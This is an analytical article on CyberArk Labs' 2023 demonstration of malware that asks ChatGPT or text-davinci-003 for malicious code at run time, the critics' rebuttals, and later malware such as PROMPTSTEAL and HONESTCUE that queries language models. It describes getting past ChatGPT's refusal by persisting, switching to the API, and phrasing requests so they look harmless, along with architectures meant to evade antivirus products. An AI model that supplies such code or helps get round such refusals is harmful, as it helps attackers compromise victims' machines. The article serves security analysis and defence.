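# CyberArk Labs' 2023 ChatGPT polymorphic malware research and the debate over it

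## What CyberArk Labs did with ChatGPT in January 2023

On 17 January 2023 the security company CyberArk published *Chatting Our Way Into Creating a Polymorphic Malware*, a blog post by its researchers Eran Shimony and Omer Tsarfati. They argued that OpenAI's language models could feed malicious code to a program already running on a victim's computer, in a new form each time, and that security software would have trouble catching it. The press covered the post widely, and malware specialists replied that its claims were misleading or false.

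CyberArk sells identity security, software that controls which people and machines can log in to a company's systems and what they can do there. Shimony was a principal security researcher at CyberArk Labs, the company's research arm, and Tsarfati was a security researcher there.

OpenAI had released ChatGPT seven weeks earlier, on 30 November 2022, as a free research preview that people used by typing into a web page. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called it a sibling of InstructGPT, an earlier family of models it had trained to follow written instructions. ChatGPT could write short programs on request, and it tended to write them differently when asked for the same program twice. Shimony and Tsarfati saw a use for this variation, which most users found a nuisance.

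### Signatures, behaviour and polymorphism

Security software recognises malware in two main ways. Signature-based detection compares a program's code with patterns from known malware, so it works well on malware that has been caught before but poorly on code that looks new. Behavioural detection instead monitors what the program does when it runs. A program that opens thousands of documents in a row and replaces each with an encrypted copy is behaving like ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files and demands money for the key), no matter who wrote it or how.

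Polymorphic malware is an old way to evade signature-based detection by changing the code from copy to copy while keeping its function the same. Marcus Hutchins, a malware researcher, gives an example in MalwareTech's *A Realistic Look at Implications of ChatGPT for Cybercrime*. A program that needs the number 2 can store 2, store 1 and add 1, start at zero and add 1 twice, or store 3 and subtract 1. The result is the same, but the instructions differ, so a signature written for the first version will miss the others. Polymorphic malware changes its own code this way every time it spreads or runs, so an antivirus company that relied only on signatures would need an endless supply of them.

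The trick is much less effective against products that monitor behaviour, because every version still does the same thing. Hutchins says antivirus stopped relying wholly on signatures more than twenty years ago. He also says polymorphic malware has to rewrite itself, which would exclude a program that fetches new code from someone else's service.

### The argument of the post

Shimony and Tsarfati began by asking the web version of ChatGPT for code injection, a technique that places code inside another running program so that it executes under that program's name. ChatGPT refused, as they had expected, although they noted that browser toolbars and add-ons inject code for legitimate reasons. They attributed the refusal to a "content filter", their term for anything that made ChatGPT decline. They got past it just by persisting, and the web version then produced code. They described this code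 as functional, but wrote in the screenshot's caption that it was not fully complete.

Next, the researchers used the API, which lets a program send requests to the model without going through the web page, and met no refusals. "The API bypasses every content filter there is," they wrote, and they published a short program that made the request, along with the model's answer. The answer contained code for delivering a payload, the part of an attack that does the harm, but the payload itself was a placeholder made of instructions that do nothing.

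Shimony and Tsarfati then asked ChatGPT for the same routine in a different form. A table in the post compares two versions, which differ in how they find the target program, gain access to it and start the inserted code. They argued that someone could repeat the request indefinitely and get unique code each time, and could also tell the model not to use particular methods that security products look for.

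The researchers then had ChatGPT write two ordinary pieces of ransomware: a routine that lists files worth encrypting and a routine that encrypts them. They called it well known that chatbots could write such code, and on what made it exciting, they wrote that "the answer is not in the code itself, it is where it happens". Much of the later press coverage, and some of the criticism, concerned whether ChatGPT could write malware, which the researchers themselves considered the less interesting half of the work.

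Malware developers normally write and test their tools on their own machines, then send the finished product to the target. That product consists of plainly malicious code, which security products can look for. Shimony and Tsarfati proposed sending a program that carried no such code. Their design centered on run-time code generation. The program would contain a Python interpreter and ask the model for the text of each malicious function when it was needed.

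A language model cannot check whether the code it has written works, so CyberArk Labs proposed testing it with the attacker's command-and-control server, which sends orders to infected machines. In their example, the server orders the program to encrypt files. The program requests an encryption routine from the model, tries it on a dummy file with known contents, and sends the result to the server, which attempts to decrypt it. If decryption succeeds, the server orders the program to encrypt the real files. If it fails, the program requests another routine and repeats the test. Afterwards, the program could delete the code it had received, which would leave investigators with less to examine.

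CyberArk's researchers therefore concluded that the malware would show nothing malicious on disk and would often hold nothing suspicious in memory. They expected it to evade signature-based products and a Windows interface that lets security software inspect scripts before they run.

The claim about signatures is reasonable, but limited. If the harmful code is absent until the last moment and differs each time it arrives, a signature for it has little to match. However, the program that requests the code stays on the disk, and an antivirus company could write a signature for that. The post makes a much weaker case about behavioural detection. Encrypting a victim's documents is equally conspicuous whether the code came with the malware or had just arrived from OpenAI, and Shimony and Tsarfati gave no reason why a product watching for that behaviour would miss it.

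### Which model answered

The web version had refused and the API had not, and the CyberArk researchers wrote that it was "unclear why this is the case". The wording suggests they assumed that both ran the same system, ChatGPT, and that only the web version had a filter.

The printed program called text-davinci-003, not ChatGPT. Text-davinci-003 was a completion model, built to continue a passage of text, whereas ChatGPT's models take in a conversation as a series of messages. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on 28 November 2022, only two days before ChatGPT, but it belonged to the older line of products. OpenAI later listed it among the "older completion models" that it withdrew on 4 January 2024.

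ChatGPT had no official API in January 2023. The Decoder's *OpenAI just opened ChatGPT-API* (2023) reported on 1 March that ChatGPT had until then been available only through OpenAI's web interface. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, published the same day, offered developers gpt-3.5-turbo and described it as the same model used in the ChatGPT product. The announcement treats text-davinci-003 as a separate model from which early testers had been migrating.

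ITPro's *Security experts develop method of generating 'highly evasive' polymorphic malware using ChatGPT* gave a different account, reporting that the researchers had used an unofficial open-source project that accessed ChatGPT through reverse engineering. They may have tried such a project at some stage, but the published program that accompanies the claim about filters uses OpenAI's ordinary developer library and names text-davinci-003 as the model.

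The comparison was therefore between two models with different safeguards. ChatGPT had two. The first was trained refusal, a learned tendency to decline certain requests. In the launch post, OpenAI said it had tried to make the model refuse inappropriate requests but admitted that it would still sometimes comply with harmful ones. The company also warned that ChatGPT was sensitive to small changes in wording and to repeated attempts at the same prompt. OpenAI's example concerned factual questions, but the weakness fits what happened when Shimony and Tsarfati persisted.

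ChatGPT's second safeguard was a moderation check, a separate classifier that screened text and could warn the user or block the content. It is unlikely to have caused the refusal CyberArk met on the web page, which almost certainly came from the model's own training. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists the categories that OpenAI's classifier was trained to recognise: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. Malicious code is not among them, so a request for code injection would most likely have passed the check.

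The model text-davinci-003 differed in that training. An OpenAI index, reproduced in Microsoft Learn's *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?*, lists it as an improvement on an InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had built on a model for completing code. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by OpenAI's researchers, says that perhaps InstructGPT's greatest limitation was that it mostly did as the user asked, even where harm could follow. The researchers had allowed this on purpose, because whether an output is harmful depends on how somebody uses it, and they left training the model to refuse for later work. In one of their tests, when a prompt told the models to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size because it was better at following instructions.

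A year before the CyberArk post, OpenAI had already told its customers that reliable refusal was an open research problem. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) said so while announcing that InstructGPT models were now the default on the API. To keep the API safe by other means, OpenAI proposed to review applications before they went live, provide filters for unsafe output and monitor for misuse.

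By January 2023 OpenAI had loosened the first of these. The change log in its *Usage policies* records that developers no longer had to wait for approval from 25 October 2022, and no longer had to register their applications from 9 November. OpenAI would rely on automated and manual monitoring to find violations. The filter was available as the Moderation endpoint, a free service that developers could use to check text in their own products, but calling it was optional. CyberArk's printed program did not call it, and doing so would probably have made no difference, given what the classifier was designed to detect.

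Put together, this accounts for most of what the authors found unclear. The API had not switched off ChatGPT's filter. Their program was talking to a model whose makers had put little effort into refusal, over a channel where OpenAI mainly looked for abuse after the fact. (After-the-fact monitoring is worth something against this particular design, since every infected machine would need a working OpenAI account and the company could close it.)

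The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* reports that Jan Leike, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, described text-davinci-003 as largely equivalent to the InstructGPT models but not identical, and expected basically all the earlier limitations to persist in milder form. The model may therefore have had some refusal training that InstructGPT lacked. The post also documents only one refusal on the web and one answer through the API, which is too little to show how often either model would have behaved differently.

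### The missing evidence

Shimony and Tsarfati opened their post by claiming that ChatGPT "could easily be used" to create polymorphic malware, and that this malware could easily evade security products with very little effort from the attacker. The post contains no test of these claims. It names no security product, gives no detection rate and includes only fragments of code, with a promise to release some of the source code later. They also promised material on communication with the command-and-control server, which they said could be done discreetly in several ways, but they did not describe any of them. The Stack pointed out at the time that they had not explained how the malware would regularly call ChatGPT unnoticed. This omission seems to merit more attention than it got, since the whole design depends on those calls.

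ITPro reported that the proof of concept had taken the researchers weeks to create and that it evaded most of the products they tested it against. "Most anti-malware products are not aware of the malware," Shimony told the press. If this is accurate, the researchers had a working program and ran it against real security software. But nobody else can check the result, because the number of products, their names and their configurations are unknown. It is also unclear whether the products had behavioural detection switched on, or whether the malware did anything harmful during the tests.

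The weeks of work also seem inconsistent with "very little effort". The design may have taken weeks and still been quick to copy, but the researchers did not make that argument, and anyone copying it in January 2023 would have had only the fragments to work from. The post said that the code often held nothing suspicious in memory, but Shimony went further and told ITPro that it executed "without leaving a trace in memory". Yet Shimony said in the same interview that such malware handles its malicious code only in memory, and code has to be in memory to run.

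### Hack in the Box and ChattyCaty

Three months later, on 21 April 2023, the two researchers presented the work at Hack in the Box Amsterdam, a security conference. HITB's *ChatGPT* (2023), the abstract of the talk, named the malware ChatyCaty (the slides spell it ChattyCaty). The abstract defined polymorphic malware more broadly than Hutchins did, as any malware that constantly changes its appearance or behaviour, by whatever technique, so a program that fetches new code from a model qualifies. It also claimed that ChatGPT removed the cost and difficulty of giving polymorphic malware new functions while it is already in use.

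One part of the design had changed since January, when the infected machine tried out each new routine itself and the server checked the result. The talk described modules "tested in an isolated environment" before use, and Shimony and Tsarfati's slides for it, *ChatGPT*, show a validator separate from both the server and the program on the victim's machine. Faulty code would then fail where the victim could not see it.

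The slides also show that the researchers preferred text-davinci-003. By April they could have used gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, and they discussed it, but the slide after their section on filters reads "Text-Davinci-003 for the win". They put the price at half a cent for 210 tokens, the fragments of text by which OpenAI charges, so they could afford to ask again when a routine failed. The challenges they listed included validation and the generated code's dependence on software that the victim's machine might not have.

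ChattyCaty was the code that the January post had promised. The talk included demonstrations of it, and the last slide linked to a public repository. The abstract repeated the claim that the program would be very difficult for anti-malware products to detect, again without numbers to support it.

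## Why some saw a new threat and others saw hype

An analyst who found CyberArk's program on an infected computer would find no payload in it, and the attacker might not have chosen one yet. The payload would arrive later, over a connection to a well-known service, in a version that no antivirus company had seen before. None of this requires ChatGPT to write especially good code, so the design deserved serious consideration even from people with a low opinion of ChatGPT's programming.

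Shimony argued at more length that the threat was new in *Hacking ChatGPT* (2023), a 1 February episode of CyberArk's podcast. He said hackers had previously copied snippets from ChatGPT into malware that they delivered in the usual way, whereas CyberArk's program kept requesting code after it reached the victim. The program could inject code into other programs, record keystrokes, survive a restart and encrypt files, and Shimony thought more functions would be easy to add. He said the work had taken weeks of part-time effort and reckoned that a state or criminal organisation could do more in less time, though "very little effort" suggests an attacker with fewer resources than a state.

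The stated purpose of the research was to warn defenders. Shimony said it was better for security researchers to build such malware before criminals did, because security companies would then have time to prepare. He advised companies to watch for programs other than a browser contacting OpenAI, and called such traffic "pretty worrisome". About a minute earlier, he had said that the malware's network activity did not look malicious. Both statements can be true if companies are not monitoring for this traffic, and in January 2023 few probably were. A company that follows his advice needs only one rule to catch it, although the rule will also raise some false alarms about developers who use the API legitimately.

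### The headlines

The story reached the trade press within a day. Dark Reading's *ChatGPT Could Create Polymorphic Malware Wave, Researchers Warn* (2023) reported that ChatGPT had been writing highly advanced malware with no malicious code in it. In fact, ChatGPT wrote the malicious code, and the program without any was a skeleton that, by Shimony's account, the researchers added themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Creates Polymorphic Malware* makes the same mistake, and its report of a "new strand" suggests malware already in circulation. CyberArk's post showed two versions of an injection routine with an empty payload, two components of ransomware and a plan for combining such parts.

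Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Is Pretty Good at Writing Malware, It Turns Out* likewise credited ChatGPT with crafting sophisticated polymorphic malware, and predicted that it would make hacking much easier for script kiddies, unskilled hackers who rely on other people's tools. The demonstration is poor evidence for that prediction because Shimony was highly skilled. He told the podcast that he had a wide background in malware development and had found about a hundred previously unknown vulnerabilities.

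An entry in the online AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, went further than any of the headlines. *Researchers Demonstrate ChatGPT's Ability to Generate Evasive Polymorphic Malware* includes a machine-written explanation that classes the demonstration as an "AI Incident" on the ground that it directly led to harm to property and communities. CyberArk described a proof of concept with no victims. The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view, but the demonstration will still be included in any count of the entries.

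The exaggeration came from CyberArk's researchers, whose summary at the top of their post claimed that the malware could easily evade security products. Infosecurity Magazine and Gizmodo both quoted that claim. The narrower claim, about products that rely on signatures, came much further down, so a reader in a hurry would have missed it.

### BlackMamba

In March 2023 HYAS Labs, part of the security company HYAS, demonstrated the same idea as CyberArk and made a bolder claim for it. It built BlackMamba, a keylogger (a program that records what the victim types). Dark Reading's *AI-Powered 'BlackMamba' Keylogging Attack Evades Modern EDR Security* (2023) describes a harmless-looking program that used a language model to generate a new keylogging routine each time it ran, then sent the captured passwords and card numbers out through Microsoft Teams. HYAS did without the command-and-control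 server that CyberArk's design had used to check the generated code, so the victim's machine would contact only OpenAI and Microsoft.

HYAS also reported a test, which CyberArk's post had not. The researchers ran BlackMamba against one endpoint detection and response (EDR) product, security software that records what programs do on a computer and raises an alert when the pattern looks wrong. They identified the product only as "industry leading" and said it often raised no alerts. They concluded from this that such malware was "virtually undetectable" by current products.

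In *ChatGPT Can Generate Mutating Malware That Evades Modern Security Techniques*, Hill quotes Jeff Sims, the HYAS engineer behind BlackMamba. Sims argued that an attacker could take behaviours that security products normally catch and combine them so unusually that a product's model would not recognise the pattern. His argument concerns behavioural detection, which CyberArk's researchers had barely addressed. It has little to do with whether the code changes, because an unusual combination of behaviours would be just as unusual if a person had written it once and never altered it.

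Hill's article for Tom's Hardware presented CyberArk's and HYAS's work together as malware that EDR could hardly catch, although it noted that both were only proofs of concept. The claim later appeared in an academic survey, *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025), which describes BlackMamba as "effectively evading" EDR systems without mentioning that HYAS had tested only one.

### Hutchins's five objections

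Marcus Hutchins responded to CyberArk in a February 2023 MalwareTech article, where he called the company's claims "either misleading or false" and gave five reasons.

Hutchins began with the code, which he said did not work. In his experience, ChatGPT struggled to write working code in general, and because it answered the same request differently each time, he found it a nightmare to debug several pieces and fit them together. He saw the variation that CyberArk valued as a defect. He was right that ChatGPT was unreliable, but Shimony and Tsarfati had said so too, and their design tested each routine and asked again if it failed. This works well for encryption but less well for code injection, because the surest way to learn whether an injection routine gets past the security software on a given machine is to run it there, and a failed attempt may expose the attacker.

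Hutchins then objected that security products no longer depend on signatures. Besides watching behaviour, they run suspicious programs in a simulated computer (emulation) or an isolated one (sandboxing). He wrote that none of these methods is vulnerable to polymorphism. Shimony had told the podcast that "many security products are based on signatures". Both statements can be true, because a product can use signatures without relying on them alone. Hutchins's objection has little force against the narrow claim in CyberArk's post, which concerns products that rely on signatures, but it is close to decisive against the broad claim at the top of the post unless CyberArk can show that behavioural products failed too.

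Later measurements complicate both positions. The survey *Large Language Models in Cybersecurity* (2024) reports a study by Botacin in which every antivirus engine recognised some versions of model-written malware and none recognised others. It also reports work by Pa Pa and colleagues in which several commercial antivirus and EDR products missed model-written programs. Neither result isolates the effect of fetching code at run time, but together they make it unlikely that the products of the time caught everything.

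*The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (2026) bears more directly on signatures. It reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6, a far stronger model than CyberArk had, repeatedly generated a data-stealing payload, with automatic testing and repair. The model left the joins between the payload's modules unchanged, and a single signature aimed at those joins caught every version. This result counts against both CyberArk's assumption that new code each time would leave a signature nothing to match and Hutchins's view that signatures were largely obsolete. But an attacker who knew about it could presumably ask the model to vary the joins too, and security software would still need to see the code, which in CyberArk's design exists only briefly and in memory.

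Hutchins also criticized the choice of Python. Windows does not run Python programs by itself, so an attacker has to package them with a loader. Hutchins argued that once the code is inside the package, changing an encryption key works better than mutating the code. This is a good objection to malware that someone rewrites with ChatGPT before shipping it, but it mostly doesn't apply to CyberArk's design, in which the attacker ships the interpreter and the changing code arrives later, outside the package. Signatures can still match the package itself, which stays the same unless the attacker disguises it by other means.

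Hutchins also called the scheme extremely convoluted, with several points of failure, and said that it relied entirely on ChatGPT not detecting and blocking it. CyberArk's post doesn't address this. An ordinary criminal server can also go down, but its owner wants the malware to work, whereas OpenAI has every reason to block it. This weakness belongs more to the demonstration than to the idea, since a similar program could in principle query an open-weight model on a machine that the attacker controls. Its traffic would then no longer be disguised as ordinary use of a reputable service.

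Hutchins's last objection was that criminals already had something far better, crypting services. MalwareTech's *Code Mutation (Polymorphism)* (2015) describes how a criminal encrypts a malicious program so that it no longer matches known signatures, then attaches a small piece of code, called a stub, to decrypt it in memory. Antivirus companies respond by writing signatures for the stub, and the criminal changes the stub. Someone who controls thousands of infected machines might lose a few hundred each time a stub becomes known, which can happen every few hours for the largest networks. Hutchins wrote in 2023 that commercial crypting services evade both signatures and most modern antivirus technology.

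This objection seems to me the most damaging of the five, because even if the evasion works, attackers would have no reason to use CyberArk's design. Hutchins gave no detection rates for crypting services, so his "exponentially" rests on his experience. CyberArk's program does have the advantage of carrying no payload on the disk, whereas a crypted program carries its payload there in encrypted form. But malware that downloads its payload from an attacker's server has the same advantage and needs no language model.

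### What defenders had seen before

SentinelOne, which sells EDR software, made a similar case against HYAS in *BlackMamba ChatGPT Polymorphic Malware*, which examined the features that were supposed to make BlackMamba hard to catch. Attackers had already hidden their traffic in reputable services such as Dropbox, Pastebin and Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. Polymorphic malware had already helped push the industry beyond signatures. Keeping malicious code in memory was also an established trick, and SentinelOne wrote that it would not defeat a good endpoint product.

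Attackers had indeed used reputable services this way before. The Stack's report on CyberArk recalled that affiliates of DarkSide, the ransomware group behind the Colonial Pipeline attack, had probably routed their commands through the workplace chat service Slack. The technique was familiar, but attackers kept using Dropbox and Slack because it often worked, and SentinelOne itself conceded that some security companies might have catching up to do.

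A co-founder of the Canadian security company Field Effect gave a better reason for doubt in the company's *The brass tacks of AI and cybersecurity*. There are only so many ways to record keystrokes, and each leaves signs in the operating system. Once a security product can detect a technique, rewriting the code around it makes no difference. The co-founder compared malware to an aeroplane that anyone can still recognise by its wings after someone repaints it and adds wheels.

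The same author asked whether the EDR product detected the original, handwritten keylogger when HYAS ran it. If the product missed that too, it did not detect the keylogging technique itself, and the language model had contributed nothing. HYAS had not reported such a comparison, or said whether the product was a trial version, whether it was up to date, or whether analysts were reviewing its logs, as they would in many companies. The lack of such a comparison is just as much a problem for Shimony's statement to ITPro that most products did not detect CyberArk's malware.

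Field Effect's article unintentionally contains the best argument for CyberArk's side on behavioural detection. Legitimate software often uses the same techniques as malware, which the article calls probably the most irritating part of building an EDR product. Shimony had given examples on the podcast: the writing assistant Grammarly injects code into other programs, and many ordinary applications set themselves to relaunch after a restart. A product that blocked all such behaviour would be unusable, so attackers have some room to hide. They had this room before ChatGPT, though, and the article says the difficulty has nothing to do with polymorphism.

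IBM's specialists were also skeptical. Matthew Kosinski, a staff editor at IBM, interviewed several of them for an article on AI-generated malware. Ruben Boonen, who attacks clients' systems at their request to find weaknesses, did not think BlackMamba would have any success in that work. He had seen no demonstration of AI enabling something that was impossible without it.

### Is it polymorphism?

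The dispute was partly about the meaning of "polymorphism." Hutchins's definition required malware to rewrite itself, and by that standard CyberArk had not shown polymorphism at all. In the 2015 article, he had already described polymorphism as malware that generates its own new stub and replaces the old one. Shimony used the word for any malware that keeps the same algorithm while the instructions that carry it out change, no matter who changes them.

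The wider usage also has a history. Cluley's *Server-side polymorphism* explains that virus writers had been building mutation engines into their programs since the early 1990s, and that antivirus companies learned to cope by studying the engines. Criminals then moved the engine to a server, where nobody else could examine it. SC Media's *The emergence of crimeware as a service* describes a version in which an infected machine receives its malicious code on demand from such a server. This is nearly CyberArk's design, with a criminal's computer in place of OpenAI's. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2024), the current entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, is closer to Hutchins's usage. It defines polymorphic code as software that can change its own footprint as it runs, each time becoming a different version with the same purpose.

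The field has used "polymorphic" in both senses, so CyberArk's use was defensible. The server-side precedent weakens CyberArk's claim of novelty, though. It also exposes a weakness in using OpenAI as the engine, because antivirus researchers could not get at a criminal's server, but they or anyone else could buy access to text-davinci-003 and generate as many samples as they liked.

Whether Hutchins or Shimony is right about the word "polymorphic," a program that fetches fresh code from OpenAI might evade detection or might be caught. The dispute over the word was easy to confuse with the dispute over detection because "polymorphic" sounds like a claim about evasion. Gizmodo's readers in particular had reason to take it as one, because Gizmodo explained the term with a definition from the security company CrowdStrike. That definition describes viruses that evade signature-based tools by mutating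 through new decryption routines, which CyberArk's design did not have.

### Who stood to gain

Almost everyone in the debate sold security products or services. CyberArk and HYAS got international attention for discovering a threat. SentinelOne said good products could already handle it, then invited readers to request a demonstration of its own. Field Effect complained that fearmongering about AI benefits security companies at their customers' expense, and the same article called the company's own service the most effective "on the planet". IBM also sells detection products. Hutchins, who had nothing to sell in his article, blamed the industry's marketing teams for inventing problems for AI to solve.

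He also warned that the publicity could create its own evidence. If he announced that he had hidden a million dollars in a can of supermarket beans, people would go looking, and he could then cite their forum posts as proof that the money existed. He thought posts about ChatGPT on hacking forums were often this kind of evidence.

A commercial motive does not make a claim false, and here the companies had commercial reasons to reach opposite conclusions. A better test is whether outsiders could check the work. HYAS tested one product and did not name it, and SentinelOne said that it had tested ChatGPT-generated malware but gave no figures. CyberArk did at least publish its code in April, so others could examine it.

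### Where the two sides part

Apart from terminology, the two sides disagreed on four questions. The first was whether generating code at run time evades the defences companies use, including behavioural ones. CyberArk and HYAS said it does, based on thin evidence, and their critics said it doesn't, based mostly on experience.

Golo Mühr, a malware analyst whom Kosinski interviewed, expected malware developers, like any other developers, to adopt AI only when it offered a decent return on investment. He thought it would become common in malware once it was common in ordinary software. If so, the sceptics' view could be correct for 2023 but out of date a few years later.

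Gizmodo and Hutchins disagreed about whether a chatbot adds anything to what an attacker can already do. Gizmodo thought it would help beginners, while Hutchins thought beginners could not use it and experts did not need it.

Hutchins expected AI companies' filters against misuse to improve along with their models. Shimony also expected stronger filters but thought people would keep finding ways around them.

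## Whether malware that asks a model for code has appeared and evades detection

In June 2025, almost two and a half years after CyberArk's post, Google's threat analysts first found malware that queried a language model while running. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published in November, described the two kinds found that month. PROMPTFLUX, which was unfinished, was meant to evade antivirus software by constantly rewriting itself. Russian state hackers were already using PROMPTSTEAL, but it used the model only to generate a few simple commands.

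### PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL

PROMPTFLUX is a script that opens a decoy installer to hide its activity and tries to copy itself to USB drives and shared network folders. It has a function for requesting new code from Google's Gemini model that antivirus products would not recognise. One version was meant to have Gemini rewrite the entire script every hour, including the instructions for the next rewrite. Because that version would replace itself, it would meet even Hutchins's strict definition of polymorphism, which CyberArk's program did not.

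In the samples Google examined, however, the author had disabled the self-update function and limited the number of requests to Gemini. Google concluded that PROMPTFLUX was still in development or testing and could not compromise a victim's device or network.

In the summary at the top of its report, Google blurred the difference between PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL. It described both as tools that disguise their own code and create malicious functions on demand, just after saying that attackers were deploying such malware "in active operations". Anyone who read only the summary would have thought that malware with PROMPTFLUX's design had been used against PROMPTSTEAL's victims.

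APT28, a hacking group that works for the Russian government, used its PROMPTSTEAL malware against Ukraine. Ukraine's computer emergency team, which calls the malware LAMEHUG, linked it to a phishing campaign in July 2025, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). The program poses as an image generator. While the victim uses it, it queries Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for Windows commands that list details of the computer and collect documents. It runs whatever commands the model returns and sends the results to the attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group said this was the first time it had observed malware querying a language model in live operations.

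CyberArk's design was more ambitious than APT28's because it asked for whole functions, and more careful because it tested each one before use. APT28 runs its commands untested, though a command for copying documents is short and a coding model should rarely get it wrong. APT28 also ships the program as packaged Python, a choice Hutchins had criticised, and probably reaches the model with stolen access tokens for Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models. A well-resourced state group was therefore willing to use Python and to depend on somebody else's service.

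Google did not report how many machines PROMPTSTEAL infected or whether security software detected it. Newer samples had extra obfuscation (scrambling that makes code harder to analyse) and a different way of contacting the attackers' server, which suggests the developers were not relying on the model to hide the program.

Google's list for 2025 also included PROMPTLOCK, which has a model write scripts at run time to search, steal and encrypt files. This is nearly the ransomware CyberArk had imagined, but it too was a proof of concept. Attackers did use QUIETVAULT, which steals access tokens for GitHub and NPM, two services where developers share code. It then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's machine to look for other secrets.

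### HONESTCUE

The malware most similar to CyberArk's design is HONESTCUE, which Google first observed in September 2025. According to the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), HONESTCUE requests source code from Gemini, then compiles it and runs it in memory on the victim's machine. As in CyberArk's design, the file delivered to the victim does not contain this second-stage code.

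The second stage only downloads and starts the malware that does the harm. This payload is an ordinary file that the attacker keeps on a public server, in some cases Discord's. Gemini doesn't write the payload, so an antivirus company can write a signature for it as for any other malware. One version of the second stage saves the payload to a temporary file before starting it, so Google's remark that the approach leaves no payload on the disk is not true of every version.

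Dividing the work this way makes the request to Gemini look harmless, an advantage that CyberArk's researchers did not discuss. Installers also download files and run them, and Google thought it unlikely that anyone would consider the request malicious without knowing the context. Shimony and Tsarfati, by contrast, had asked ChatGPT for code injection by name, and it refused.

Google suspected that HONESTCUE was the work of one developer or a small group with limited skills, and that it was probably still a proof of concept. A single account had uploaded many slightly different samples to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines, possibly to see which ones the engines caught. Google did not publish the detection results, which would be the closest thing to the test missing from CyberArk's post.

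### Models that advise instead of writing code

Several later cases use a model for something other than code. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described the least useful of them in March 2026. It is an information stealer that makes four kinds of request to GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model that OpenAI had opened to developers three years earlier. Two of the requests each return the name of a technique for avoiding detection or disguising traffic, which the program logs but never applies. A third returns the length of a pause, between one and five seconds. The fourth returns a businesslike sentence that the program sends with the stolen data. The samples sent that data to an address on the infected computer itself, which makes sense only for testing. Unit 42 called all this "AI theater" and noted that the requests added noise that defenders were likely to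 notice.

The same article describes a dropper (a program that installs other malware) that sends GPT-4 a description of the computer and asks whether to go ahead. In one logged run, GPT-4 advised against it because a monitoring tool was present. Malware has long made such checks with built-in lists of programs to avoid, which analysts can read. When GPT-4 makes the decision, analysts may no longer be able to tell from the file which programs the malware avoids. This could help malware evade detection without using generated code.

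In CLOSEDQUORUM, models make more of the decisions. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026), written for Cisco Talos, the threat research arm of the network equipment maker Cisco, describes it as Windows malware that targets passwords and cryptocurrency without a human operator. It polls up to four models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini) on what to do next and takes the action with the most votes. Because the models choose from a limited set of actions, the harmful code is presumably in the file from the start, where a signature can match it. Talos connected the developer to forum posts about card fraud but could not confirm any attack. The public copy contained dummy keys for the model services, so the researchers never saw the whole system run.

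The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* covers PROMPTSPY, an Android program that sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen and carries out the taps and swipes Gemini returns.

Talos published two more cases at the end of October 2026. *NIK C2* (Raghuprasad, 2026) reports a live server for a hacking toolkit whose operator can send questions to OpenAI through the victim's computer, for instance to analyse stolen data. Talos had moderate confidence that this was more than a proof of concept. *Appraisal by AI* (Fetterman, 2026) describes VOLTA, which steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets in the usual way, then uses a model to profile the victim and rank the stolen items by value. Both use the model for analysis and rely on conventional code for the theft itself.

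The table compares the main cases with CyberArk's design.

| Malware | First seen or reported | What the model supplies | Model | Use on real victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberArk's program | January 2023 | Whole malicious functions, such as file encryption | text-davinci-003 | None; proof of concept |
| PROMPTFLUX | June 2025 | A rewritten copy of the malware | Gemini | None known; unable to compromise a victim |
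| PROMPTSTEAL | June 2025 | Short Windows commands | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | Yes, by APT28 against Ukraine |
| HONESTCUE | September 2025 | Code that downloads and starts the payload | Gemini | None known; probably a proof of concept |
| Unit 42's information stealer | March 2026 | Names of techniques, a pause and a message | GPT-3.5-Turbo | None known; apparently a test version |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | September 2026 | A choice from a limited set of actions | Up to four models | None confirmed |

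### Unit 42's 405 samples

The largest count so far comes from Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). Unit 42 collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI from VirusTotal, published research and Palo Alto's own analysis service. It then looked for the samples in records from computers running Cortex XDR, the company's EDR product. It found twelve, in three countries, and Cortex XDR had raised alerts for all of them. Between 15 and 20 samples appeared in separate records of files that customers' firewalls and computers had forwarded for analysis. Unit 42 reported that Palo Alto's products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer.

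The other 97% or so turned up only in sandboxes and repositories. Proofs of concept were the largest group, and some were plainly harmless. One kind of ransomware demanded payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can recover the money. Companies testing their own defences had uploaded other samples, often the same file several times during office hours. The rest were conventional malware that used an AI product's name, such as cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the filename.

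Most of the twelve samples were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that researchers believe its developers wrote partly with a language model. (Unit 42 counts seven versions in its text but lists eight, the number needed to reach twelve.) The most widespread sample was a fake recipe application that reached more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts. It got past the first checks because it carried a valid-looking digital signature, a technique that doesn't depend on AI. Cortex XDR caught it because few programs in those organisations came from the same signer and because its contents looked packed or encrypted.

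Unit 42 concluded that AI does not help malware evade detection. On the question CyberArk raised, the study is much weaker evidence than that conclusion suggests, mainly because of its dates. The endpoint records run from December 2024 to June 2025, ending in the month when Google identified PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, and HONESTCUE appeared three months later. Unit 42 did not date its 405 samples, but any built after June 2025 could not have appeared in those records and would still count towards the 97%.

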